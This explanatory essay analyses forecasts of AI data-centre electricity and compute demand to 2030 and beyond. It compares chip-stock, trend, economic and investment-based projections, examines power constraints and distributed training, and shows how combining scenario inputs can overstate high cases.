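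The simulation also draws the three inputs independently, but a company that can't extend its training runs may build a larger cluster or accept a smaller increase in training compute. The 2.6x figure is calculated on the assumption that companies build larger clusters. For this reason, the paper also extends the historical trend in power, which is 2.2x a year and leads to about 4 GW. In its summary of the paper, Epoch AI describes building larger clusters instead of extending runs as the main reason why power could grow faster than it has in the past.

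Neither study's demand calculation includes other companies' training runs, experiments or the power used to serve users. EPRI cites a forecast that all training in 2030 will use about five times as much compute as the largest run.

### Multiplying chips by watts

The chip method includes all of these uses because it starts from the whole compute stock. For mid-2024, EPRI multiplies about 4 million H100e by 1,500 watts and gets 6 GW worldwide. The watts per H100e are difficult to choose because they fall with each chip generation, and the stock contains several generations at once.

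The compute forecast for AI 2027 shows why this matters. For the end of 2027 it lists 100 million H100e at 550 watts each, which should come to 55 GW. The total it lists is 62 GW. The forecast doesn't explain the difference, but older chips almost certainly account for it. If 550 watts applies only to chips made in 2027, the sum is:

60M × 550 W + 25M × 700 W + 11M × 750 W + 4M × 1,000 W ≈ 63 GW

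The same method works for the other years. In the fourth row below, each year's chips keep their original wattage, and the oldest chips are no longer counted once newer ones make up the whole listed stock.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock (H100e) | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| Watts per H100e | 1,300 | 1,000 | 750 | 700 | 550 |
| Stock × that year's watts | 5.2 GW | 8.5 GW | 13.5 GW | 28 GW | 55 GW |
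| Each chip at its original watts | 5.2 GW | 9.6 GW | 15.9 GW | 29.8 GW | 62.8 GW |
| Total in AI 2027 | 5 GW | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

The published totals match the fourth row, with decimals dropped, in every year. The average chip in service at the end of 2027 therefore needs about 620 watts per H100e. Multiplying the stock by 550 watts underestimates the total by 11%. The error would be larger if production grew more slowly, because old chips would make up more of the stock.

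The figure of 550 watts per H100e also depends on Nvidia's product schedule. It corresponds to the Rubin generation, which AI 2027 expects to be 1.81 times as efficient as the H100. The B200 is only 1.47 times as efficient, which means about 680 watts per H100e. If half of the computing power made in 2027 still came from B200-class chips, the total would rise by about 4 GW.

For the end of 2025, the method puts the world's AI capacity at 14 to 22 GW. Between 16 and 20 million H100e were in service, depending on how long installation takes. The low end uses AI 2027's average for that year, about 880 watts per H100e, and the high end uses the 1,100 watts implied by OpenAI's disclosed capacity. Europe 2031 starts from about 30 GW, which would require 1,500 watts for each of 20 million H100e. A cluster made up entirely of H100s needs that much, so the scenario may start too high.

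### From the chip stock to 2030

EPRI projects total AI power from a baseline of 10 GW worldwide in 2025. One estimate uses the total computing power of Nvidia's chips, which had grown 2.3x a year. Dividing this by efficiency gains of 1.4x a year implies that power grows 1.64x a year, reaching about 120 GW in 2030. Another estimate assumes that chip production grows 70% a year and gives 140 GW.

Modellers can also estimate power demand from spending. Chips have been improving by about 40% a year in computing per watt and 30% a year in computing per dollar. The two rates nearly cancel out, so a dollar spent on chips buys roughly the same number of watts each year. EPRI estimates that the $371 billion large technology companies planned to invest in 2025 could pay for around 10 GW. If investment then grows only 5% a year, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecast, capacity reaches 60 GW in 2030.

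EPRI lists 100 GW for investment growth of 40% a year, but its stated method, which adds 14 GW in 2025 and 40% more each year through 2029, gives a total of about 160 GW. Stopping a year earlier gives 110 GW, so the published figure may leave out the last year.

EPRI assumes that the United States has 50% of world capacity, which puts US capacity at over 50 GW in 2030 on most of these paths. AI 2027 has 50 GW in the United States at the end of 2027, out of about 60 GW worldwide. With EPRI's share, the same world total would put 30 GW there. The location of the chips is therefore as important to a US grid planner as their number. The evidence on location is weak. Pilz and colleagues find 75% of AI supercomputer performance in the United States, but their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world total.

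### Deriving demand from the economy

Both methods described so far extend trends in the AI industry without modelling who will pay for the computing. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) instead treats AI computing as something people buy more of as they get richer. It adds AI computing to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which links the economy with energy, land use and emissions. GCAM solves for prices at which supply matches demand, so AI competes with factories and households for electricity.

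The central equation is:

E(t) = S(t) × γ(t)

E is electricity use in year t, S is the number of operations that AI systems perform, and γ (gamma) is the energy per operation, including cooling and other overheads. GCAM calculates S from two elasticities. An income elasticity of 2.5 means that demand for AI computing rises 2.5% when income rises 1%. A price elasticity of −0.7 means that demand falls 0.7% when the price rises 1%.

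In the baseline, γ stays fixed, so chips never become more efficient. US data centres for AI then use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, when they account for around 10% of the country's electricity. The 2030 figure is equivalent to an average draw of 48 GW. If sites draw about 70% of their capacity on average, as EPRI assumes in one of its conversions, they would need nearly 70 GW of capacity.

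Kim and colleagues then vary the elasticities:

- Price elasticities between −0.2 and −1.2 change electricity use by no more than 5%.
- Raising the income elasticity from 2.5 to 3.5 makes mid-century electricity use about 150% higher.

The study concludes that electricity prices or taxes alone would do little to limit AI's electricity use. This follows partly from the model's set-up, because a price elasticity only matters when the price changes, and with fixed efficiency the price of AI computing probably changes little. The large effect of income also depends on income elasticities above the range of 1.6 to 2.0 that the study's literature review supports. Even the baseline value of 2.5 therefore describes unusually fast adoption.

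The 420 TWh figure is weak evidence about 2030. If incomes grow 2% a year, an elasticity of 2.5 makes demand grow 5% a year, whereas the world's AI compute has been more than doubling each year. The level in 2030 depends heavily on calibration instead. Kim and colleagues doubled their estimate of γ to make the model match observed electricity use. They also anchored the baseline to other near-term US estimates, so its agreement with those estimates does not independently confirm them.

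The same weakness appears in the efficiency scenarios. In the "Rapid" scenario, computing performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, or 1.34x a year. Pilz and colleagues measured exactly this rate for AI supercomputers, and EPRI uses almost the same one as its low case. In GCAM, however, it reduces electricity use to levels that Kim and colleagues themselves call implausibly low. This is probably because AI use grows too slowly in the model. The baseline looks more realistic because it also leaves out efficiency gains, and the two errors offset each other.

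A check of the units supports the same conclusion. At 7.7e-11 joules per operation, 420 TWh would power about 2e28 FLOP. That total for all AI computing in the United States in 2030 is only a tenth of Epoch AI's single training run. The energy per operation is about 20 times what an H100 cluster needs at 40% utilisation. Readers can compare GCAM's electricity figures with those in other studies, but not its FLOP figures.

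The model is more useful for questions about 2040 or 2050, when present growth rates must have ended. In its results, for example, electricity use depends on how long efficiency gains last as well as how fast they are. Rapid gains that stop in 2035 hold electricity use down for a while, and then rising incomes push it up again. If gains are slow but continue, income growth outweighs them at more moderate elasticities, and the point at which it does so can shift by decades. GCAM also calculates how power stations and emissions respond, which the other two methods leave out. But the study doesn't model bottlenecks in particular parts of the grid.

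### Where the power could come from

A company that wants several gigawatts can usually afford them. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture. The H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. Even if AI developers paid for all the new gas plants and their fuel, with carbon capture, their hardware costs would rise by only around 20%. The study expected that increase to reach 40% by 2030, because as chips get cheaper, each dollar spent on them buys hardware that uses more power.

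Time is a bigger problem. Epoch AI collected these typical waits for the United States:

- under two years to build a gas or solar plant
- up to two years for delivery of a large transformer
- around five years for new power plants to get a grid connection
- about ten years to complete a transmission line.

These figures date from 2024 and need updating before use in a new scenario. The time for a gas plant also applies only if manufacturers have turbines to sell. If every data-centre developer orders turbines at once, the wait for delivery could exceed the construction time.

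The United States has expanded gas power quickly before, adding a net 250 GW of plants between 2000 and 2010, an average of 25 GW a year. But new plants need fuel, and the head of NextEra, the country's largest utility, saw pipeline construction as a possible obstacle. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had also pledged to become carbon neutral by 2030, although Epoch AI doubted that companies would keep such pledges under enough economic pressure.

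Companies can avoid some of the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site. xAI ran gas generators at Colossus until it could draw the full 300 MW from the local utility. A company can also build next to an existing power station. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but two utilities tried to cap the purchase at 300 MW, arguing that the arrangement avoided a fair share of grid costs. Few such opportunities exist at larger scales. The United States had at least 27 plants above 2.5 GW, and long-term contracts probably already covered much of their output.

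Epoch AI concluded that a single campus could get 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030. It checked this against Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre hub in the United States. Nearly 300 data centres there had a combined capacity of 5 GW, and utility plans implied about 10 GW by 2030, so a 10 GW campus would need as much power as the whole hub would by then.

### Spreading a run over several sites

A company can get around the limit at one site by training a model in several data centres at once. For this method, Epoch AI estimated that a single run could have between 2 and 45 GW by 2030. The central estimate takes five steps:

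1. US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024. At 15% growth a year, they reach 90 GW in 2030.
2. Uses other than AI grow 8% a year, from 37 GW to 60 GW.
3. This leaves 30 GW for AI.
4. The largest company gets a third of it.
5. That company devotes 80% of its share to one run, which gives 8 GW.

The 30 GW is a small difference between two large numbers, so small changes in the growth rates change it a lot. If total capacity grows 13% a year instead of 15%, AI gets about a quarter less. The calculation also assumes that AI gets only the capacity other uses leave over. If AI is more profitable, cloud companies could give it some of the capacity in step 2.

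Distributed training is technically feasible because data centres don't have to communicate constantly. Each site processes part of a batch of training data and calculates how the model should change. The sites then combine their results, update the model and start the next batch.

The first is distance, because a signal needs about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000 km fibre loop connecting the main US data centres. Each update takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run could include about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens (pieces of text) per batch, the run could reach 6e31 FLOP, 300 times the size projected for 2030.

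Bandwidth is a tighter limit. For a model with 16 trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers), one update would take about five seconds through a single modern network switch, which would limit the training run to 3e28 FLOP. But companies can install many switches and fibres in parallel, and Epoch AI expected them to have enough bandwidth by 2030 for runs of 3e29 FLOP or more. The cost would be small compared with that of the chips.

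Companies already do this on a smaller scale. According to EPRI, Google trained its Gemini models in several metropolitan areas and has reportedly built clusters whose sites are 15 to 50 miles apart. But nearby sites may still depend on the same utility. Spreading sites across the country avoids a shortage in one region, but it doesn't increase the national power supply.

### When power is the binding constraint

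Power limits AI compute when companies have more chips than they can connect to electricity. Suppliers may sell about 35 million H100e in 2026. AI 2027 uses 700 watts per H100e, so these chips would need almost 25 GW of new capacity worldwide, as much as the United States added in an average year of its gas boom. If only 15 GW became available, about 21 million H100e could run.

Epoch AI expected power to limit the largest training runs in 2030 before chip supply did. Its median estimate was that one developer could have the equivalent of 100 million H100s. With the fourfold efficiency gain, each would need about 425 watts, or 42 GW in total. The central estimate of the power available for training distributed across several sites was 8 GW, which would run less than a fifth of those chips, and only the top of the range, 45 GW, would be enough for all of them.

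In a power shortage, compute could grow only as fast as power supply multiplied by efficiency. If power grows 20% a year and efficiency 34%, compute grows about 1.6x a year, well below the 2.25x in AI 2027. Owners might also scrap chips that still work, because replacing H100s at 1,000 watts with Rubin chips at 550 watts per H100e provides 1.8 times the computing power from the same grid connection. A model with a fixed four-year chip lifetime would leave out these early retirements.

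The evidence so far suggests that packaging and memory limited chip production in 2025. There could still be local power shortages, because chips can be sold and then sit in a warehouse waiting for power. A growing gap between the number of chips sold and the number running would suggest that power had become the constraint. Modellers who assume a fixed installation delay of one or two quarters would miss this change.

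Electricity supply may also constrain training and serving users differently. Companies can serve users from many smaller sites with spare power, and some of this work can move between regions as the load on the grid changes. A large training run needs much more power at one site or a few well-connected sites. The largest runs could therefore fall behind the trend even if total supply is sufficient.

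### The 9 GW supercomputer

Based on the growth of individual AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues also expect power to become the main constraint by 2030. The power needs of the leading systems doubled about every year between 2019 and 2025. Starting from Colossus, which needed 300 MW in March 2025, they project that the leading system will need 2 GW in June 2028 and 9 GW in June 2030.

Rounding the growth rate changes the power projected for June 2030. The paper gives the rate both as 2.0x a year and as a doubling every 13 months. Starting from March 2025, the first leads to 11 GW and the second to 8.6 GW. The 90% confidence interval for the rate, 1.6x to 2.2x a year, leads to a range of 3.5 to 19 GW.

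The central figure lies within EPRI's range of 4 to 16 GW. Pilz and colleagues use a slower growth rate than EPRI's 2.6x, but they start from 300 MW for the largest computer, much more than the roughly 80 MW for the trend in training runs. A computer can be larger than any single run requires, so the two projections do not measure quite the same thing.

Pilz and colleagues consider the requirements for chips and money achievable. Two million chips would be between 1 and 27% of the world's production in 2030, and the hardware cost of $200 billion is compatible with plans such as OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project. But the site would also need 9 GW of power, which is about the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. They consider a 2 GW site feasible in 2028, but expect a 9 GW site to face problems with permits, equipment and local opposition. Companies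 would then probably spread training over several sites.

Growth has kept up with the projection so far. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 MW. Doubling every year from March 2025 would have led to about 850 MW by then. Growth of 1.8x a year would now be enough to reach 9 GW in June 2030. Even at that slower rate, the site would have to add about 4 GW in the final year, close to the most that Epoch AI thought an entire campus could get by 2030.

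## How alternative branches are chosen and combined

A model gives one result for each set of inputs. To get several branches, a modeller decides which inputs are uncertain enough to matter, picks high and low values for them, and combines these values in one of four ways:

- change one input and keep the others fixed
- change several inputs together to fit a story, such as an AI boom
- calculate every combination
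- draw random values for the inputs many times and look at the spread of results.

How the modeller combines uncertain inputs can greatly change the high branch. If three inputs could each plausibly turn out twice as high as expected, the high branch might be 8 times the median under one method and 3.3 times under another.

### Finding the inputs that matter

Some regulations apply only to AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses six inputs to project how many notable models will pass such thresholds. To find out which inputs matter, Epoch AI varied each from its lowest to its highest value while holding the other five constant.

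The length of training runs and the computing power that a dollar buys made little difference to the number of models above 1e26 FLOP. Their plausible ranges span a factor of 3 to 10, while Epoch AI puts the range for investment in 2030 at a factor of about 300, although its own scenarios run from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of 33. The number of models close in size to the largest training run matters a lot in the early years and hardly at all by 2030, when 1e26 FLOP will be far below the largest runs. A sensitivity test therefore ranks the inputs for only one output at one date.

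Changing one input at a time can also hide a bottleneck, because an input may have no effect unless another changes with it. In the chip model behind AI 2027, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) both grow 1.65x a year. If only one of them grows 2x a year, production stays the same because the other limits it. If both grow 2x a year, the world's chip stock at the end of 2027 is 160 million H100e instead of 100 million.

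Epoch AI based its high and low values on past trends, clusters already under construction and a survey of 13 of its staff, who gave a median and a 10th and 90th percentile for two of the inputs. For its low investment value, it assumed that companies finish the clusters they are building and then stop spending more. The starting level may also need a range, because recent studies of data-centre electricity differ by orders of magnitude even for past years, as the IEA's Thomas Spencer showed in a talk reported in IO+'s *the energy industry needs to understand more about compute*.

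Branches that vary only one input tend to lie close together. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assumes that six large technology companies expand their sites by 15, 25 or 35% a year. The companies' electricity use in 2030 then ranges from 239 to 295 TWh, a difference of only 23%. This range shows the effect of the pace of expansion but leaves out uncertainty about efficiency, chip supply and how heavily the companies use their sites, so the actual uncertainty is much larger.

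### The IEA's four cases

In April 2025, the IEA published four scenarios for the electricity use of all data centres, which was 415 TWh in 2024. The IEA started from the IT industry's projections of server shipments and varied its assumptions about adoption, efficiency and supply bottlenecks.

| Case | Difference from the Base Case | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | | 945 TWh | about 1,200 TWh |
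| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, stronger supply chains, more flexible siting and operation | about 1,250 TWh | over 1,700 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same digital services, with more efficient software, hardware and buildings | 800 to 945 TWh | about 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, local bottlenecks, tight supply chains | about 700 TWh | about 700 TWh |

Some of these figures follow from the IEA's descriptions of the scenarios. In Lift-Off, consumption triples by 2030 and is 45% above the Base Case in 2035. In Headwinds, it levels off at around 700 TWh after 2030. In High Efficiency, savings reach more than 15% by 2035, so the 2030 value depends on how early they occur.

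The 2035 figures are easy to confuse with those in the IEA's *Energy supply for AI*, which range from 790 TWh in Headwinds to nearly 2,000 TWh in Lift-Off. The figures in *Energy supply for AI* are for the electricity that power stations have to generate for data centres, which is 10 to 15% more than the data centres consume.

High Efficiency is the only case that changes a single kind of input, so efficiency accounts for its whole difference from the Base Case, about 200 TWh in 2035. Lift-Off is about 500 TWh above the Base Case because of higher demand and easier supply together, and the total doesn't show how much each contributes. No case combines fast adoption with high efficiency. If the saving of about 17% in High Efficiency also applied to Lift-Off, electricity use in Lift-Off would be around 1,400 TWh in 2035.

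Growth in electricity consumption slows sharply after 2030 in all four cases. In the Base Case, consumption grows 15% a year until 2030 and about 5% a year afterwards. If it kept growing at 15%, it would reach 1,900 TWh in 2035, more than in Lift-Off. No case has growth continuing at its earlier pace, possibly because the shipment projections cover only about five years and later growth has to rest on other assumptions.

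### What changed in the 2026 update

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% from 2024, which the IEA describes as in line with its projections. Its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) therefore left the Base Case almost unchanged, at 950 TWh in 2030, which implies growth of about 14% a year from 2025.

The main change was to Lift-Off, which moved closer to the Base Case for the next few years. The update says that bottlenecks have made more aggressive near-term growth less likely:

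- Transformers take two to three years to arrive, and gas turbines around five.
- A grid connection can take five to ten years in many places.
- The shortage of HBM could last until at least late 2027.

The IEA raised the possibility of an even higher case after 2030, when these bottlenecks should ease. The High Efficiency and Headwinds cases changed little, but they now separate from the Base Case later because investment is strong and people are adopting uses of AI that need more energy. *The IEA Weighs in* calls the lower near-term path for Lift-Off the only significant revision. Its writer, currentclimatedp, had peer-reviewed the 2025 report while working at the US State Department.

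The stable total hides a strong assumption that growth in AI's electricity use will slow. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. In the Base Case it grows around 25% a year, a little more than tripling to about 465 TWh by 2030. If it kept growing 50% a year, these sites alone would use over 1,100 TWh in 2030, more than the Base Case total for all data centres.

The IEA bases the slowdown on physical limits. It cites analysts who estimate that HBM production can support at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. The Base Case adds around 20 GW a year by 2030, not counting cooling. But suppliers could sell 35 million H100e in 2026, which would already need a little over 20 GW without cooling, or almost 25 GW with it. If that extrapolated figure is roughly right and most of the chips are soon running, the Base Case can hold only if yearly additions stop growing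 now, four years before the projection ends.

### McKinsey's investment cases

McKinsey's *The cost of compute*, by the consulting firm, asks how much companies would have to invest in data centres for AI between 2025 and 2030. It has three cases:

| Case | Capacity added | Capacity in 2030 | Investment | Investment per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained demand | 78 GW | 109 GW | $3.7 trillion | $47 billion |
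| Middle | 125 GW | 156 GW | $5.2 trillion | $42 billion |
| Accelerated demand | 205 GW | 236 GW | $7.9 trillion | $39 billion |

McKinsey gives the 2030 capacity only for the middle case. That figure implies a starting capacity of about 31 GW, which the table adds to the other two cases.

Each case adds about 1.6 times as much capacity as the one below it. Investment rises more slowly than capacity, so each gigawatt costs about a fifth less in the highest case than in the lowest. At the middle case's cost per gigawatt, the lowest case would require $3.2 trillion and the highest $8.5 trillion.

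McKinsey's cases bundle demand and supply even more tightly than the IEA's. The lowest case combines supply-chain problems, technological disruption and geopolitical uncertainty, and in the highest these barriers ease. In the lowest case, 47 GW less capacity gets built than in the middle one, which could reflect either weak demand or limits on supply. The cause matters to a utility because its new power stations may stand idle if demand is weak, whereas customers delayed by a shortage of chips or transformers will still need the power later.

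None of the three cases isolates the effect of efficiency either. McKinsey mentions that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported cutting training costs 18-fold and running costs 36-fold compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. But it expects more experimentation and training to offset most such gains, so it treats efficiency as having little effect on total demand in the long run. The IEA's High Efficiency case assumes instead that efficiency improves and people use no more AI than before.

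### Combining fixed and sampled inputs

In Epoch AI's model counts, each scenario sets three of the six inputs by hand, and a simulation draws random values for the other three: how much compute a dollar of hardware buys, how long training runs last, and how compute is spread across models. Running the simulation many times gives a range of results for each scenario.

| Value in 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
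|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models per year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over 10% of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Result: models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI's charts show an 80% interval around each path, but these intervals cover only uncertainty in the sampled inputs. The interval around the median path therefore assumes that investment reaches $200 billion and doesn't measure how likely that is.

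In the aggressive scenario, two of the three fixed inputs are about five times their median values and the third is nearly twice its median, but the number of models above 1e26 FLOP is only 2.2 times as high, because that will be a low threshold by 2030 and spending more on the largest run adds few models above it. Investment matters more for a higher threshold such as 1e28 FLOP, which a model first exceeds in 2027 in the aggressive scenario and in 2029 in the conservative one.

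Epoch AI also checked whether the resources each scenario requires could exist. Its scenarios fix investment in the largest cluster, but other models need computing power too. In the first drafts of the median and aggressive scenarios, the training runs of 2030 together needed an unreasonable amount of electricity. Epoch AI therefore cut investment in the largest cluster by half in the aggressive scenario, from $2 trillion, and by a third in the median scenario, from about $300 billion.

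After the cut, training needs around 50 GW in the median scenario and 700 GW in the aggressive one. Epoch AI expected all AI uses to need about 100 GW in 2030, so the median scenario is feasible if training gets half of that. It calls the 700 GW plausible but unlikely. Even that assessment seems generous, because the estimate behind Europe 2031 is that lithography limits all AI chips combined to 780 to 870 GW.

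### Calculating every combination

Modelling every combination avoids having to choose which ones to show. *Powering the Future of AI* (Hemmati, Oluleye and Charitopoulos, 2026) studies Europe's power system with demand projections from the IEA, McKinsey and the market-data company ICIS. It applies seven cases to each projection, which gives 21 branches, and compares them with a baseline without AI. The extra demand in 2050 ranges from 73 to 723 TWh.

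Grids quickly become too large to read. Three values for each of six inputs make 729 branches. A large grid may also contain little independent evidence. These 21 branches all depend on three demand projections, and an error in one projection affects seven of them.

In three of the seven cases, the AI boom collapses and data-centre capacity shrinks at some point between 2035 and 2045. The model plans only five years ahead, so it builds power stations for demand that later disappears. On the ICIS path, electricity then costs €2 to €4 more per megawatt-hour than if the boom had continued, even though peak demand is lower. About 40 GW of extra gas plants remain, and the system builds fewer wind farms, solar farms and batteries. Branches in which demand only grows faster or slower would miss this cost, because it arises when demand falls after the plants have been built.

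### Stacked assumptions

When a modeller sets several inputs high at once, the resulting branch is usually much less likely than any one of those high values. Suppose AI's power demand is the product of three independent factors, such as the number of chips, the watts per chip and an overhead, and each has a 10% chance of being more than twice its median. The chance that all three are more than twice their medians is then 0.1%.

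A common assumption for such factors is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve, so a factor is as likely to be half its median or less as twice its median or more. The 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle. For each factor, the standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore:

ln 2 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 0.54

When independent factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of factors:

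√3 × 0.54 ≈ 0.94

The 90th percentile of the product is then:

e^(1.28 × 0.94) ≈ 3.3 times the median

Setting all three factors to their own 90th percentiles gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the median. On a log scale, this is ln 8 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 2.2 standard deviations above the median, or about the 98.7th percentile. If the median is 100 GW, the all-high branch reaches 800 GW, while the 90th percentile of the combined result is only 330 GW. The all-low branch gives 12.5 GW, while the 10th percentile of the combined result is 30 GW.

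A modeller who wants a single branch at the 90th percentile can set each factor to about 1.5 times its median, which is its 77th percentile. The more factors there are, the further the all-high branch overshoots the 90th percentile. With six factors, the all-high branch is 64 times the median, while the true 90th percentile is 5.5 times the median.

These results change if the three factors are correlated. An AI boom, for example, could raise all three, making high values more likely to coincide. If every pair of logarithms has the same correlation r, the true 90th percentile is 2^√(3 + 6r) times the median.

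| Correlation between each pair | True 90th percentile | Percentile of the all-high branch |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 2.3x | 99.9th |
| 0 | 3.3x | 98.7th |
| 0.25 | 4.4x | 96.5th |
| 0.5 | 5.5x | 94.2nd |
| 1 | 8x | 90th |

Random sampling avoids the stacking error only if the modeller gets the correlations between factors right. Drawing each factor independently makes the range too narrow if the factors tend to rise together. There is little good evidence on the correlations because AI has gone through only one boom of this size, but modellers can run the simulation with several correlation values and show how much the result changes.

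### When demand and efficiency rise together

Electricity use is demand divided by efficiency, so a positive correlation between the two narrows its range. Suppose that demand and efficiency each have a 90th percentile of twice the median. If they are independent, the 90th percentile of electricity use is 2.7 times its median. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 2 times the median. A branch that combines twice the median demand with half the median efficiency gives 4 times the median electricity use in both cases, but it is at the 96.5th percentile without the correlation and the 99.5th with it.

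Efficiency and AI use are likely to be positively correlated. More efficient chips and software make AI cheaper, so people use it more (an effect known as the Jevons paradox), and new uses become affordable. The IEA says that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but that generating a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, they could have done 15 times as many tasks of the same kind, though much of the gain probably went into harder tasks.

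Investment can also link the two. Epoch AI notes that companies may work harder to improve hardware when AI investment is high, but it does not include this effect in its model counts.

In the IEA's High Efficiency case, demand for digital services stays the same as in the Base Case, which probably makes the savings too large. With the price elasticity of −0.7 from Kim and colleagues' economic model, a 17% cut in energy per task would raise use by about 14% if the price of AI computing fell by the same percentage. Electricity use in 2035 would then be only 5 or 6% below the Base Case, at about 1,100 TWh instead of 970 TWh. The increase in use could be smaller, because prices also depend on the cost of chips and buildings.

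A power shortage would reduce the savings further, because companies could use any electricity they save to run chips that are not yet connected to power. Their total electricity use would then stay the same until the shortage ends.

### An earlier overestimate

Data-centre scenarios have been badly wrong before. *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (Andrae and Edler, 2015) projected that data centres would use about 3,000 TWh in 2030, with a best case of around 1,100 TWh and a worst case of nearly 8,000 TWh. The IEA's Base Case for 2030 is now below that best case, despite an AI boom that nobody was modelling in 2015.

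Andrae and Edler's main error was to underestimate efficiency gains. They tied electricity use to fast-growing data traffic and assumed that the energy needed per unit of traffic would fall too slowly to offset that growth. Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates*, instead counted the equipment in use and its power. They found that data centres' electricity use rose 6%, from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018, while their computing work grew 6.5-fold.

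Energy per unit of computing fell about 20% a year. If it had fallen 10% a year, consumption in 2018 would have been about 540 TWh. The sevenfold range between Andrae and Edler's best and worst cases did not make their scenarios reliable, because all the branches had the same weakness.

An IEA range from 2024 may also turn out too high. Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) gives it as 620 to 1,050 TWh for data centres and cryptocurrencies in 2026, with a base case of just over 800 TWh. Another 15% of growth in 2026 would bring data centres to about 560 TWh, so cryptocurrencies would have to use 240 TWh for the total to reach 800 TWh.

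Efficiency gains are still unlikely to hold AI's electricity use flat. Many of the savings of the 2010s came from moving work out of small server rooms, where machines were often idle, into large cloud data centres. AI chips are so expensive that owners already try to keep them busy, which leaves less idle time to cut. Cooling offers less room for savings too. The IEA estimates that lowering power usage effectiveness (PUE) from 1.6 to 1.2 saves a quarter of a site's electricity, but the best large sites are already at 1.1 to 1.2.

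Between 2010 and 2018, computing work grew about 26% a year while the energy used per unit of work fell 20% a year, so the two nearly cancelled out. The computing that leading AI chips do per watt now rises 30 to 40% a year, at least as fast as in the 2010s. These gains could keep electricity use flat only if the world's stock of AI computing power grew no more than 40% a year, but it roughly tripled in 2025.

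## Modelling policy changes

Governments can change the supply of AI compute by subsidising power stations, restricting chip exports or, as in Texas, pausing grid approvals. To estimate the effect of such a policy, a modeller builds a baseline under the existing rules, changes one rule, and traces its effect on chips, electricity or ownership. The estimated effect is the difference between the new scenario and the baseline.

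Suppose a country's baseline has 50 GW of AI data centres in 2030. With a reform that speeds up grid connections, the model gives 60 GW, so the estimated effect is 10 GW, or 20%. This estimate can survive some errors in the model but not others:

| What the modeller got wrong | True baseline | True path with reform | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 GW | 60 GW | 10 GW, 20% |
| Assumed 25% too many watts per chip | 40 GW | 48 GW | 8 GW, 20% |
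| Counted a 5 GW site twice | 45 GW | 55 GW | 10 GW, 22% |
| Missed a chip shortage that limits the country to 52 GW | 50 GW | 52 GW | 2 GW, 4% |

Assuming too many watts per chip inflates both paths by the same factor, so the 20% difference between them is still right. Counting a site twice adds 5 GW to both paths, so the 10 GW difference is still right. Overlooking the chip shortage affects only the path with the reform, so this error doesn't cancel. The baseline stays below the 52 GW limit, but the reform works by connecting more chips to the grid, and the country has only enough chips for another 2 GW.

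Errors cancel in a comparison of the baseline and the policy path only if both come from the same model. If the baseline extends a historical trend and the policy path starts from a budget, a mistake in the budget calculation changes only the policy path.

### The AI Manhattan Project

In a July 2025 scenario by Berg and Ho, the US government starts a national AI project, pools the chips of private companies, and raises spending. The main calculation sets spending at 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year, to match the Apollo programme. The scenario is named after the Manhattan Project, but that project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, and using that share would halve the result.

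The first section explained the formula for training compute. Over three years, the budget buys hardware worth about $780 billion at first-year prices, or about 17 million H100e. This hardware performs 1.2e29 FLOP in 100 days with 8-bit numbers.

The second estimate, based on Nvidia's sales, starts with $99 billion of AI hardware already in the United States, adds about $230 billion a year, and gets 27 million H100e. It isn't clear why this is 10 million more than the first method gives. If the $230 billion is all hardware, the higher spending explains about 3 million and the existing chips another 2 million, but the notes don't explain the other 5 million. Both methods then assume 100 days and 40% utilisation, so comparing them can't test either assumption.

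The headline result is a training run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the historical trend in training compute. At 4x a year, a baseline starting from Grok 3 in early 2025 reaches 2e29 FLOP in mid-2029, and one starting from GPT-4 reaches it a few months later. The lead is therefore between a year and a half and two years. If the project achieved only 30% utilisation, its training run would be a quarter smaller while the baseline stayed the same, and the lead would shorten by about two and a half months.

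Most of the lead comes from pooling chips under one organisation. Berg and Ho note that $244 billion a year is roughly what US companies would spend on Nvidia's hardware anyway if sales kept to their trend, so the project adds few chips. They estimate that pooling would give the largest developer four to five times as much compute, or about a year's lead at 4x annual growth. This part of the result is more reliable, because an error in utilisation would affect a single company and the pooled project equally. The rest probably comes from using every chip for one training run, whereas companies need most of theirs for experiments and for serving users.

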